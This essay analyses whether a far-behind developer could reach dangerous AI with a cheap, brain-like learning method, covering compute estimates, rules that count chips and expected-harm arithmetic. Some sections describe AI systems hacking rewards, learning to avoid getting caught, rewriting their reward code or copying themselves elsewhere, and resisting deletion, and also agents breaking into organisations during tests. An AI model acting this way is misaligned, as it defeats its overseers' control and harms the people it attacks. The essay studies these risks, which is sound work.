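The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. Byrnes describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons, and thinks it is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building it have to fit in the human genome, and evolution changed them only a little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same design. A person who has never operated a remote-controlled robot can learn to do it in a few hours without a redesigned brain. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that developers make up for the lack with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

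The cortex shows that some algorithm can do these things. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple, and weaker still that anyone will find it soon. One commenter under the post thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch.

Another objection is that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the algorithm. Byrnes doesn't deny this. There are dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations based on them are toys. He compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that may have an elegant proof even though nobody has found one. He also concedes that breakthroughs which could have come years earlier are rare when there is a lot of money to be made. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, but suitcase design, unlike AI,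 did not attract billions of dollars a year in research spending.

Researchers have looked for something better than the transformer, but Mamba, RWKV, xLSTM (a modern relative of the LSTM) and Based only roughly match it. The commenter who lists these designs infers that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. The commenter also quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and AI, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, there may be no large discovery left for a small team to make.

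However, these architectures are a narrow sample. Developers train all of them to predict human text and adjust their weights in much the same way. The shared bottleneck could lie in that training rather than in learning algorithms generally. The architectures' record is a good reason to doubt that someone will find a cheap replacement for the transformer, but a weaker reason to doubt that someone will find a cheap method that learns differently.

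### One gaming graphics card

Byrnes guesses that a system with human-level ability, thinking at human speed, would need about one consumer gaming graphics card, even to train it from scratch. He also puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Byrnes doesn't defend his estimate in this post and refers readers to an earlier post. He does point out that LSTMs and transformers already follow different scaling curves, so a method unlike either could follow a very different one.

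A commenter reaches a higher figure by reasoning from the brain's computation. By a rough estimate, a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 in mid-2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Few people could afford experiments on that scale until recently, so past failures may be weaker evidence about the next decade than they seem. Even so, the commenter would not put the chance of general intelligence within ten years above about 25 per cent on these grounds alone.

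One objection is that a gaming graphics card has too little memory. The brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times more than the card holds. But nobody knows whether an engineered version would need a separate number for every connection.

A more important objection for a far-behind developer applies even if a gaming card will one day be enough. Compute has driven most of the progress in AI so far, and the first working version of a technology tends to be inefficient, which a developer with plenty of chips can tolerate. The commenter therefore expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. An early version might need, say, 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime,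 which would cost around $200 million at the same price.

The table shows how long each of these training runs would take on ten H100s, roughly the equipment Byrnes expects researchers to use. The times are for chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second without pause, so real training would take longer.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with GPT-4 | Time on ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
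| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 | 1/1,000 | 23 days |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 | about 1/70 | 11 months |
| Early version, 1,000 times less efficient | 3 × 10^26 | 15 times as much | 950 years |

Byrnes replies that researchers would remove most of the waste early, while the method still seemed irrelevant. They wouldn't want to wait a year to test each change, so they would first spend a few months making the algorithm faster. The disagreement is therefore about whether the method would become efficient before it did anything impressive. If a wasteful version can do something that language models can't, the developer with the most chips will probably build it first. A small team has a chance if the method does nothing impressive until it is efficient.

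### Thirty person-years or fewer

Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before anyone takes the method seriously. Once it does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, he expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He expects this final phase to last two years at most, and he doesn't rule out it happening within a single training run.

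The difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. A language model becomes useful quickly because it copies what people have written, but it then has trouble going beyond what people know. A system that copies nobody has to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the work is in getting such a system to the level of a skilled person, and passing that level takes little more. Once developers had the brain's algorithm working at all, they could give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that shared what they learned. They could also look up details in 100,000 existing papers about the brain.

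None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks an AI that could do excellent AI research would already be excellent at almost everything else, so the important step would have happened before self-improvement began.

The records of DeepMind's Go programs fit his account less well than he suggests. A commenter estimates from one of them that each tenfold increase in compute moved the program up by two to four standard deviations within the range of human players. By that estimate, going from a skilled human level to well beyond the best player would take 30 to 300 times more compute. A developer that had reached the skilled level with ten chips would need 300 to 3,000 chips to reach the higher level in the same time, or would have to take longer.

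Another difficulty is that evolution works in small steps and mostly keeps changes that help, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many parts that were useful before the rest existed. If there are 20 such parts, each hard to discover, a team that had worked out some of them might have a mediocre or very expensive general intelligence, with years of research still to do. Another commenter answers that people who copy a finished machine don't have to repeat its history. A copy of a modern steam engine, built piece by piece, may not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replies that an incomplete version of the algorithm might do something, but nothing that language models can't already do, so it would not count as impressive.

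Developers might also combine the new method with a language model. DeepMind's original AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved through self-play. If a brain-like method could use human data in a similar way, early versions would be useful sooner, and capability would rise more gradually. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. In his example, Alice says "Huh?" when Bob says something she doesn't understand, and she would probably learn less if her brain made her repeat his words instead. The critic replies that the argument requires only that developers get some benefit from human data, and they have far more of it than a person encounters in a lifetime.

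A hybrid would also favor whoever had the best language model. That is usually the leader, although a far-behind developer could use an open model a few months older.

One of Byrnes's more detailed critics estimates a chance of about 3 per cent that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. The estimate excludes cases where larger groups deliberately hold back, for example under an international agreement. The chance could well be higher in those cases, because a hidden project would have more time.

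### Learning without copying people

The standard method has a safety advantage that Byrnes expects a brain-like method to lack. In pretraining, a model that sees a word in some context learns to produce that word in the same context, so it picks up people's habits and aims along with their words. People don't learn from each other so directly. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream. The onlooker learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want some. Most people also have an instinct to fit in with others, and a system without that instinct could understand people very well but have no wish to treat them well.

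Byrnes uses made-up odds to show how much language models depend on copying. In his example, a model with random weights correctly answers a hard mathematical problem with probability 10^−50. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, and later training to 30 per cent. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, and reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the model could already do. In a brain-like system, reinforcement learning would have to build all the behaviour from nothing. The system's desires would come from its reward function, the code that determines what is rewarded.

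Mistakes in that code lead to reward hacking, as with OpenAI's circling boats and a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Transformer remarks that such behavior is more serious when the task is to manage a hospital or a power grid. Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind researcher, told the publication that an approach based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous", and that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercializing models trained on human writing.

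Better reward code might not be enough. Developers can punish only the bad conduct they notice, so training may teach a system to avoid getting caught. The system would also plan with its own learned estimate of future reward, which could be wrong about things it had never tried. It would usually correct the estimate once the reward failed to arrive, but that would be too late if it had already rewritten the reward code or sent a copy of itself elsewhere. Byrnes also expects the system to keep changing its weights as it works, so a safety test would apply only to the version tested.

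People seem to be a counterexample, since brains do produce kindness. Byrnes agrees, and thinks the genome builds compassion into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, which he is trying to work out. He is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, partly because developers would choose the rewards themselves, whereas evolution shaped people's desires only indirectly. On this account, much of the danger is that someone will find the learning algorithm before anyone knows how to write the reward code, and a developer that hopes to overtake everyone else has little reason to wait for that code.

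The contrast with the standard method may be shrinking. Byrnes suspects that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is weakening the good conduct that models learn from human text, and cites users who say that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones did. If developers could build a hybrid, with a brain-like method on top of a language model, some of that good conduct might survive, and people would have more time to notice if it didn't.

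### How much has to be new, and who would find it

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that if language models can't become generally intelligent, how far away the danger is depends on how much has to be new. He is replying to people who conclude that it is far away. Yann LeCun would keep deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and replace the language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, would combine deep learning with something else. Byrnes's method would still be machine learning. He places it in the same broad category as DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, but expects a bigger change than the move to transformers.

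Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In a common version of the rule, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

x / (x + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important discovery within nine years and a one in four chance within three. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so the formula gives an even chance of a discovery of that size within sixteen years and a one in four chance within about five. Byrnes's own guess in 2025 was "probably 5 to 25 years".

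The formula uses only the age of the last great discovery, so its estimate depends on which discovery one picks. Alexander argues that progress should be faster than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. But even a good estimate of when someone will find a new method would not show how much compute the method will need.

Alexander expects the leading developers to benefit most. They won't risk a new method while scaling works. If it stops working, they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have and then continue with the chips they already own. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into scaling up, which nobody would have to repeat. While scaling continues, the leaders have less reason to take alternatives seriously, which leaves a far-behind developer some room. Well-funded start-ups have the same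 room, and one of them, Ineffable Intelligence, already works on reinforcement learning without human data. Finding the method first would help little if the leader could copy it a few months later and run it on far more chips. But in Byrnes's scenario, the leader might not know there was anything to copy.

### What language models did next

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models would not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", and that people would find out quite soon whether he was right. One of his tests for general intelligence is whether a system can write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

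By February 2026 he was putting the claim more carefully. He said in an interview that the models could probably do more than he would have guessed beforehand. He had also stopped predicting a plateau, since chess programs have never stopped getting better at chess either. He still thought language models would never match the brain in some abilities, and that they struggled more as a task moved further from their training data.

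Their use in research has grown a good deal since then, as Anthropic's figures for Claude show. This doesn't refute Byrnes's claim, because people still supervise the work and much of it resembles things programmers have done before. But it does make the claim less important for forecasting, since a model that is poor at truly new ideas can still speed up research considerably.

A clearer test may be whether models can build up knowledge. Byrnes expects that a model trained repeatedly on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and eventually get worse. One reply is that people also make progress by teaching what they have learned to the next generation, and a developer could do the same with successive models. Another is that models could run experiments and people could check the results before a developer trains new models on them. Leading developers already use their models to help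 build the next ones, so better evidence should appear within a few years.

The brain's algorithm might take little compute to run whether or not language models reach general intelligence. But if language models reach it before anyone finds the algorithm, the leaders will have huge numbers of AI researchers to look for the algorithm and will probably find it first. Byrnes disagrees because he expects language models to remain research tools, much like search engines. A small, far-behind developer's chance therefore depends heavily on whether he is right about the limits of language models.

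### Rules that count chips

Some AI laws use training compute to determine which models need attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A United States executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10^26. Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 operations is 500 times below the European threshold. The European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities, but only if it knows the model exists.

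Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, explains that compute has suited regulators well because few organisations can afford a huge data centre, data centres of that size are hard to hide, and the size of a training run gives some warning of what the model will be able to do. Small models remove all three advantages. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. Commonly quoted rates, with algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient and chips 1.3 times as cheap each year, imply a similar fall of about 900-fold. A fixed compute threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models even if nobody discovered the brain's algorithm, and that discovery could have the same effect almost at once.

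*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considers what regulators might do if many more developers reached the frontier by less predictable methods. Caputo wrote it when several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs. He suggests that regulators could follow each line of research and watch for breakthroughs, since there would probably be fewer promising methods than companies. He admits that this would fail if a new architecture made small models dangerous without warning. The only option left would be more monitoring, and he worries that a government able to watch everyone's use of AI closely could abuse people's rights.

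So far the leaders have kept finding ways to benefit from scale, as Caputo said they might. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Rules based on compute still cover today's most important systems, and the situation Caputo's proposals were designed for has not arrived.

Byrnes has little hope for rules of either kind. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that once people knew how to train such a system, tens of thousands of actors around the world could do it, and governments would find it almost impossible to keep track of ten H100s. Knowing where the giant data centres are would help only slightly. He also complains that campaigners' focus on language models lets researchers who want to replace those models with something more powerful present their work as the safe alternative.

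He may be too pessimistic if the first working version is inefficient. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations would need a large data centre, and inspectors could stop it before anyone made the method efficient enough to need only ten chips. But the inspectors would have to recognise the system, which might not resemble a language model.

### Policing research

Barnett, who found that half of the innovations he studied would have been possible with eight H100s, warns against concluding that nobody can govern algorithmic progress. He thinks limits on compute probably need legal measures alongside them. He also raises the possibility that strict limits could encourage researchers to look for methods that take little compute to develop and use, which such limits are least able to control.

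MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines the two approaches. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s could perform a human lifetime's worth of operations in about seven months, so someone who already knew the brain's algorithm might not need more chips than the limit allows. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the agreement. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means.

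*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking that countries comply with an agreement, but deliberately leaves open which research the agreement should restrict. A brain-like method makes that especially hard to decide, because a ban limited to language models would miss it, and a ban certain to include it might have to cover small experiments with learning algorithms and perhaps some ordinary neuroscience.

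Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose a very small team. Suppose everyone who knows about a forbidden project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it each year. With 1,000 staff, somebody would almost certainly report it within a year. If the project needed only 30 person-years of work, there would be a 74 per cent chance that nobody ever reported it.

Byrnes thinks regulating people who play with toy models and publish the results is "a hell of an ask", and too unlikely to be worth discussing. He points to an earlier United States attempt to restrict exports of an algorithm. The restrictions failed to stop it from spreading, and the courts found them unconstitutional.

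Yet in his own account, the 30 person-years come at the end of a much longer period in which researchers develop the method openly and learn from one another's papers. A ban could slow that open research even if it didn't catch the last small team. If universities stopped funding the work and people stopped publishing it, a hidden project would have to solve a problem on its own that the whole field has not solved in decades.

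A ban could seriously harm science. Governments would have to question researchers about their ideas, and a broad ban might stop safety work such as Byrnes's own study of the brain's reward function. If the ban came after the crucial paper was published, governments would also have to deal with everyone who had already downloaded it.

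## More dangerous, or only less likely to succeed

A cheap, brain-like method may never turn up, and it could be very dangerous if it did. Both can be true, and the same goes for the less exotic methods that a far-behind developer might try. The danger of an attempt depends on both its odds of success and the harm that success would do, plus whatever harm it does if it fails:

expected harm = p · h + (1 − p) · a

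Here p is the chance that an attempt reaches a dangerous level of capability, h is the expected harm if it does, and a is the expected harm if it doesn't. Harm runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst catastrophe anyone has in mind, such as human extinction).

### Copying the leader or betting on a long shot

Suppose a far-behind developer can either copy the leader or commit all its resources to a method that is unlikely to work. These numbers are invented, and they leave out a for now.

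| | p | h | p · h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the leader | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| Long shot | 0.002 | 0.6 | 0.0012 |

The long shot is only a fifth as likely to succeed, yet its expected harm is 20 per cent higher. In general, it is more dangerous than copying when

h (long shot) / h (copying) > p (copying) / p (long shot)

In the example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 5. If p for the long shot were 0.0015 instead of 0.002, the right side would be about 6.7, and copying would be more dangerous. Nobody knows such probabilities nearly that precisely, so the rule is more useful for identifying what two people disagree about than for settling which of them is right.

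Because h can't exceed 1, there is also a limit to how much more harmful the long shot can be than copying. It can be at most ten times as harmful if copying has an h of 0.1, and at most twice as harmful if copying has an h of 0.5. Someone who thinks the standard method is fairly safe therefore has more reason to worry about a change of method than someone who already expects a powerful system built the standard way to end in disaster, who has little.

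The value of p for copying depends on what counts as dangerous. If it means reaching a fixed level of capability, p may be close to 1, because on the open market a copier that lags by a year or two will eventually match almost anything the leader has now. Copying would then look far more dangerous than any long shot, even though the copier may add little danger, since the leader will already have had the same capability for a year or two. The comparison is fairer if "dangerous" means dangerous in the world as it is when the system arrives, and a figure as low as 0.01 could then make sense.

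*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the same two quantities in an economic model of companies racing towards artificial general intelligence. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Giving every company more resources always brings the expected arrival forward. If there are few companies, it also makes disaster less likely once general intelligence arrives, but if there are many, it makes disaster more likely. A limit on chips could therefore reduce p but increase h when there are few companies. The companies in the model choose how careful to be, not which method to use, so the result applies only loosely to unproven methods.

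A high h might not deter a desperate developer either. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, companies in the model sometimes keep racing even when they expect winning to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

### Fifty long shots

It is easy to ignore one project with a 0.2 per cent chance of success, but there could be many such projects. Investors already count more than 40 new AI research companies. If 50 developers each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed is

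1 − (1 − 0.002)^50 ≈ 0.095

or about 10 per cent.

The attempts wouldn't really be independent, because many of them might depend on the same unknown fact. Say there is a 5 per cent chance that a cheap route to general intelligence exists, and that if it does, each developer has a 4 per cent chance of finding it. Each attempt still has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, but the chance that anyone succeeds is now

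0.05 × (1 − 0.96^50) ≈ 0.043

The average number of successes is still one-tenth, because if the route exists, about two of the 50 developers find it. If the first success would be a catastrophe that leaves nothing for the second to damage, the overlap more than halves the risk. If the world could survive each success, the overlap doesn't reduce the expected harm.

Researchers also tend to work on the same ideas. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI researchers have always crowded around popular ideas and neglected unfashionable ones, including neural networks for decades. They cite an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Fifty developers might therefore be trying only a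 handful of methods.

One success also makes others more likely. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that many people thought impossible until someone set it. Once a developer shows that something works, its rivals know their own effort won't be wasted, so they put in far more. Unproven methods might therefore fail for years and then succeed for several developers within months.

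### When a failed attempt does damage

The total depends heavily on the assumption that failure is harmless. The long shot in the example fails 99.8 per cent of the time, so almost all of a, the average harm per failure, is added to the total. An average harm of only 0.0012 would double it.

Some attempts spend money and produce nothing usable. Others produce a system that is too unreliable to sell but works occasionally. An attacker can tolerate unreliability much more easily than a business can, because a failed attack loses the attacker almost nothing, whereas a business has to find and repair every botched job. An agent that completes 2 per cent of the jobs it tries is worthless to a business, but with the same success rate against 1,000 badly protected websites, it would break into about 20.

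A narrow system can also be dangerous even if it is far behind the frontier. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, with biology as an exception. A specialised model that predicts how viral proteins interact with their hosts could help someone develop a weapon. By their figures, training DeepMind's original AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Ten H100s running at full speed could do that in under three hours. A biological model that could help to make a weapon would belong under p rather than a, even though its developer would still look like a failure compared with the leader.

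A weak system might also turn against people if it had aims of its own. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons it might act before it was strong enough to win. If it expected its developer to delete it, even a small chance of success could look better than none. It might want much less than control of the world, or it might overestimate its abilities. Such an attempt could hurt people nearby, but it would also warn everyone else while there was still time to act.

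An AI project might still do harm even if it never produces anything worth deploying. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, and some took only basic techniques. They count against the view, in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development.

Still, a failure has to do a lot of damage to matter as much as a small chance of catastrophe. If 1 on the harm scale meant a loss of $100 trillion, roughly the world economy's annual output, the long shot's p · h would be $120 billion. A failed attempt would have to do that much damage on average to matter equally, and few software accidents do nearly that much. So apart from dangerous biology, failure probably adds little to the total unless p is much smaller than in the example.

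### Whether a system nobody can steer can become capable

A more hopeful possibility is that p and h fall together. If developers can't control a system, they may also be unable to get useful work out of it, in which case the worst systems would never become powerful.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it takes the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They also cite self-driving cars, where Waymo reportedly had the most careful safety culture and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and was set to close in 2025, and Uber had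 to sell its self-driving unit.

They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning with a single goal over a long period, which is known for producing reward hacking. They expect agents trained this way to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in messy, real-world situations. This directly challenges the worry about systems that learn only by trial and error.

Byrnes reviews the optimists' side of the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He discusses Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, who think alignment should carry over to new situations better than capability does, because people find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, a person who has no idea how to make a plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI that learns people's preferences could therefore predict what they would want in situations far beyond its abilities.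 But most of this case depends on the AI learning from people, so it is less reassuring about methods that use no human data.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue the reverse. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing in the world corrects slightly wrong aims if the system behaves well in training. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, therefore predicts a "sharp left turn", in which systems begin to work well far outside their training but their alignment doesn't keep up. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions helps them act intelligently in new situations, but does less to keep their actions in line with human values. On this view, the problem is mostly that the system has the wrong aims, not that it misunderstands what its supervisors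 want.

Byrnes thinks part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about supervision. If people stay involved at every step, they can say what they want whenever the AI finds a new option. An AI that learns alone can come up with ideas, keep the good ones and build on them. It might discover options that its designers never considered, and nobody would be there to object to any of them. Byrnes leans towards pessimism, though he doesn't claim to know how such an AI would turn out.

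For a far-behind developer, the kind of control that is missing probably matters more. To become capable, a system has to respond to training on the tasks its developer measures, but it doesn't have to behave well anywhere else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were good enough to find previously unknown flaws, so the strongest version of the hopeful argument is already false. A weaker version could still be true, because some systems surely are too erratic to get far.

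Even then, the comparison with the standard method might not change. Let h be the share of successful systems that end in the worst catastrophe, and assume that the others do no harm. In the example, h is 0.6 for the long shot. If half of the catastrophic systems would have proved too erratic to succeed, p falls from 0.002 to 0.0014 and h to about 0.43, so the expected harm halves, from 0.0012 to 0.0006. But if the same is true of copying, its expected harm also halves, to 0.0005, and the long shot is still 20 per cent more dangerous.

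The argument helps only if a lack of control holds back unproven methods more than the standard one. It might, because a developer with few chips can't retrain a system every time it misbehaves. But much of the pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from customers and regulators, and a hidden project doesn't face that pressure.

### A late rival in a defended world

A rival that arrives late has to deal with whatever the leader's systems have done by then. They might, for example, have found and repaired flaws in important software before the rival's system could exploit them. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader with more chips can run more copies of its model, and run them faster, which helps even if the rival's model is nearly as good.

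Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers the opposite case, in which the hostile AI is the strongest in the world. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that if the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could protect buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. If so, the strongest AI should defend at least as well against a much weaker one. But Buterin also assumes that society will move faster than it did in 2025, when, he says, many government services still ran on pen and paper.

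Defence is harder when an attack is much easier to launch than to stop. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Defence also gets harder as the number of attackers grows. If defences stop 99 per cent of attempts at a catastrophic attack and 100 rivals each try once, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

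Otherwise, the question is mainly whether defenders have enough time. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute might need about two years to reach the leader's present level. Two years is long enough to repair a lot of software, but probably not to install new filters in most of the world's buildings.

A sudden jump could eliminate this advantage. If the rival finds a method that is 100 times as efficient and keeps it secret, its effective compute rises from a tenth of the leader's to ten times the leader's. It goes from two years behind the leader to two years ahead, and the defences are then out of date. Byrnes would bet that the transition takes perhaps a couple of years rather than a single training run, but he expects people to waste most of that time. Outsiders might at least see the change coming if it happened on the open market, but a hidden project wouldn't show them its results.

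The rival would still have few chips, so it couldn't run many copies of its new system. The leader might hold out by running a huge number of weaker systems. Having more chips would help the leader much less if Byrnes is right that a human-level system could run on one gaming graphics card, because the rival could then run thousands of copies on stolen or rented machines.

An international agreement could strengthen or weaken the defence, depending on its terms. If a sanctioned project keeps improving its systems and uses them to protect everyone, a hidden rival faces a harder task each year. If the agreement stops progress everywhere, as MIRI's draft treaty would, the defenders are left with roughly the systems they had when it began. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar concern in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, warning that if governments restrict AI that can find flaws in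 software, defenders lose it while determined attackers can still train their own.

### When the leader copies the discovery

We have assumed so far that the far-behind developer keeps its discovery to itself. On the open market, it probably couldn't do so for long, and the main danger might then come from the leader using the same method.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a far-behind developer has a 2 per cent chance of finding a method that works but that it can't take to a dangerous level with its own chips. There is a 50 per cent chance that the leader copies the method, and a 50 per cent chance that the leader then reaches a dangerous level with it. The chance that all of this happens is

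0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

If the leader's greater care keeps h down to 0.3, the expected harm is 0.0015, which is more than the 0.0012 from the far-behind developer reaching a dangerous level by itself. An attempt that does no direct harm can therefore still cause harm through its effect on the leader.

The leader may even be waiting for this, since it has little reason to risk a new method itself while scaling still works, as *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study a similar incentive in *AI Safety and Competition*, which models when companies release AI that might be unsafe. A company may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments instead of running its own. A leading developer could likewise let small research companies try new methods first, especially since it can buy one that succeeds.

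Looped layers, which academics with little compute helped to develop, may be an early example of a leader copying an unproven method. OpenAI says it limited its use of them in GPT-6 Astra. If so, a leader can copy a method with some restraint. A leader also has more people to study the method and more compute for monitoring than the developer that found it.

Competition could weaken that restraint. Choi and colleagues find that companies are more likely to rush out unsafe AI when their technologies are closely related. Copying makes technologies more closely related, and by the time a leader copies a method, several of its competitors may be copying it too. A leader that scaled up a new method tenfold within months would also have little experience of how the method failed at smaller scales.

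The far-behind developer's method still matters, because without it the leader would have had nothing to copy, at least for a while. But a policy aimed only at small developers would miss most of the risk in this example. Having leaders test a new method at each scale before moving to the next might do more good. Pilz and colleagues similarly recommend that the biggest developers look for dangerous capabilities in general first and share what they learn before others catch up.

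If only one project were sanctioned, the leader wouldn't see a hidden rival's method unless inspectors found it. The inspectors would then learn that the method worked, and perhaps how, and governments would have to decide whether the sanctioned project could use it. Keeping the results secret and unused would be safer than scaling up the method, but other countries might not believe that anyone had done so. Even news of a small project's success could encourage others to try.

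### The methods side by side

The table compares the four unproven methods with Byrnes's, which would need much less compute. Each entry is a judgement followed by the main reason for it. "Success" means reaching a dangerous level of capability with about a tenth of the leader's compute or less, before the leader's progress makes that level ordinary.

| Method | Chance of success for a compute-poor developer | Loss of insight | Harm short of success | Who else pursues it |
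|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended evolutionary search | Judged low: reliable tests of new training methods take too much compute | Judged small for evolved code, which people can read, and large for new weights, which they can't | Judged moderate: evolved agents refused fewer harmful requests | Judged many: Google DeepMind uses it, and open-source versions exist |
| Aggressive recursive self-improvement | Judged low: AI researchers still need chips for experiments | Judged moderate to large: people check fewer rounds, and faults can carry over | Judged moderate: safety training can wear off before the model becomes powerful | Judged many: OpenAI and Anthropic run the loop on more chips |
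| Autonomous agents with little checking | Judged very low: they save staff time but little compute | Judged small if someone reads the records, large if nobody does | Judged high: agents broke into real organisations during tests | Judged nearly everyone: small teams can use existing models |
| Architectures that are hard to inspect | Judged low: the savings so far are tenfold at most, and the leader can copy them | Judged large: part of the reasoning never appears in words | Judged small: unreadable reasoning does no damage by itself | Judged several: ByteDance, universities and reportedly OpenAI |
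| Byrnes's much cheaper method | Judged very low in any one year, but high if the method exists and a small team finds it first: it would need few chips | Judged very large: researchers would have to study a new kind of system from the beginning | Judged small at first: Byrnes expects early versions to do little of note | Judged few: the idea is a minority view, though some start-ups pursue related ones |

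On these judgements, unchecked agents are the most likely to hurt someone soon and the least likely to take a far-behind developer past the leader. The much cheaper method is the opposite, with little harm along the way and perhaps the highest h. Two people could therefore agree on every entry and still rank the methods differently, if one cares mostly about accidents in the next few years and the other mostly about human extinction.

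The table also treats each method separately, although a developer could combine them. For example, unchecked agents might run an evolutionary search over looped architectures. If their gains didn't overlap, three methods that each made training 2.2 times as efficient would together make it more than ten times as efficient, though the leader could combine the same methods with ten times as many chips. Combining methods would raise p, but it would also raise h, because nobody would have read the agents' records, reviewed the code they wrote or learned to interpret the resulting model.
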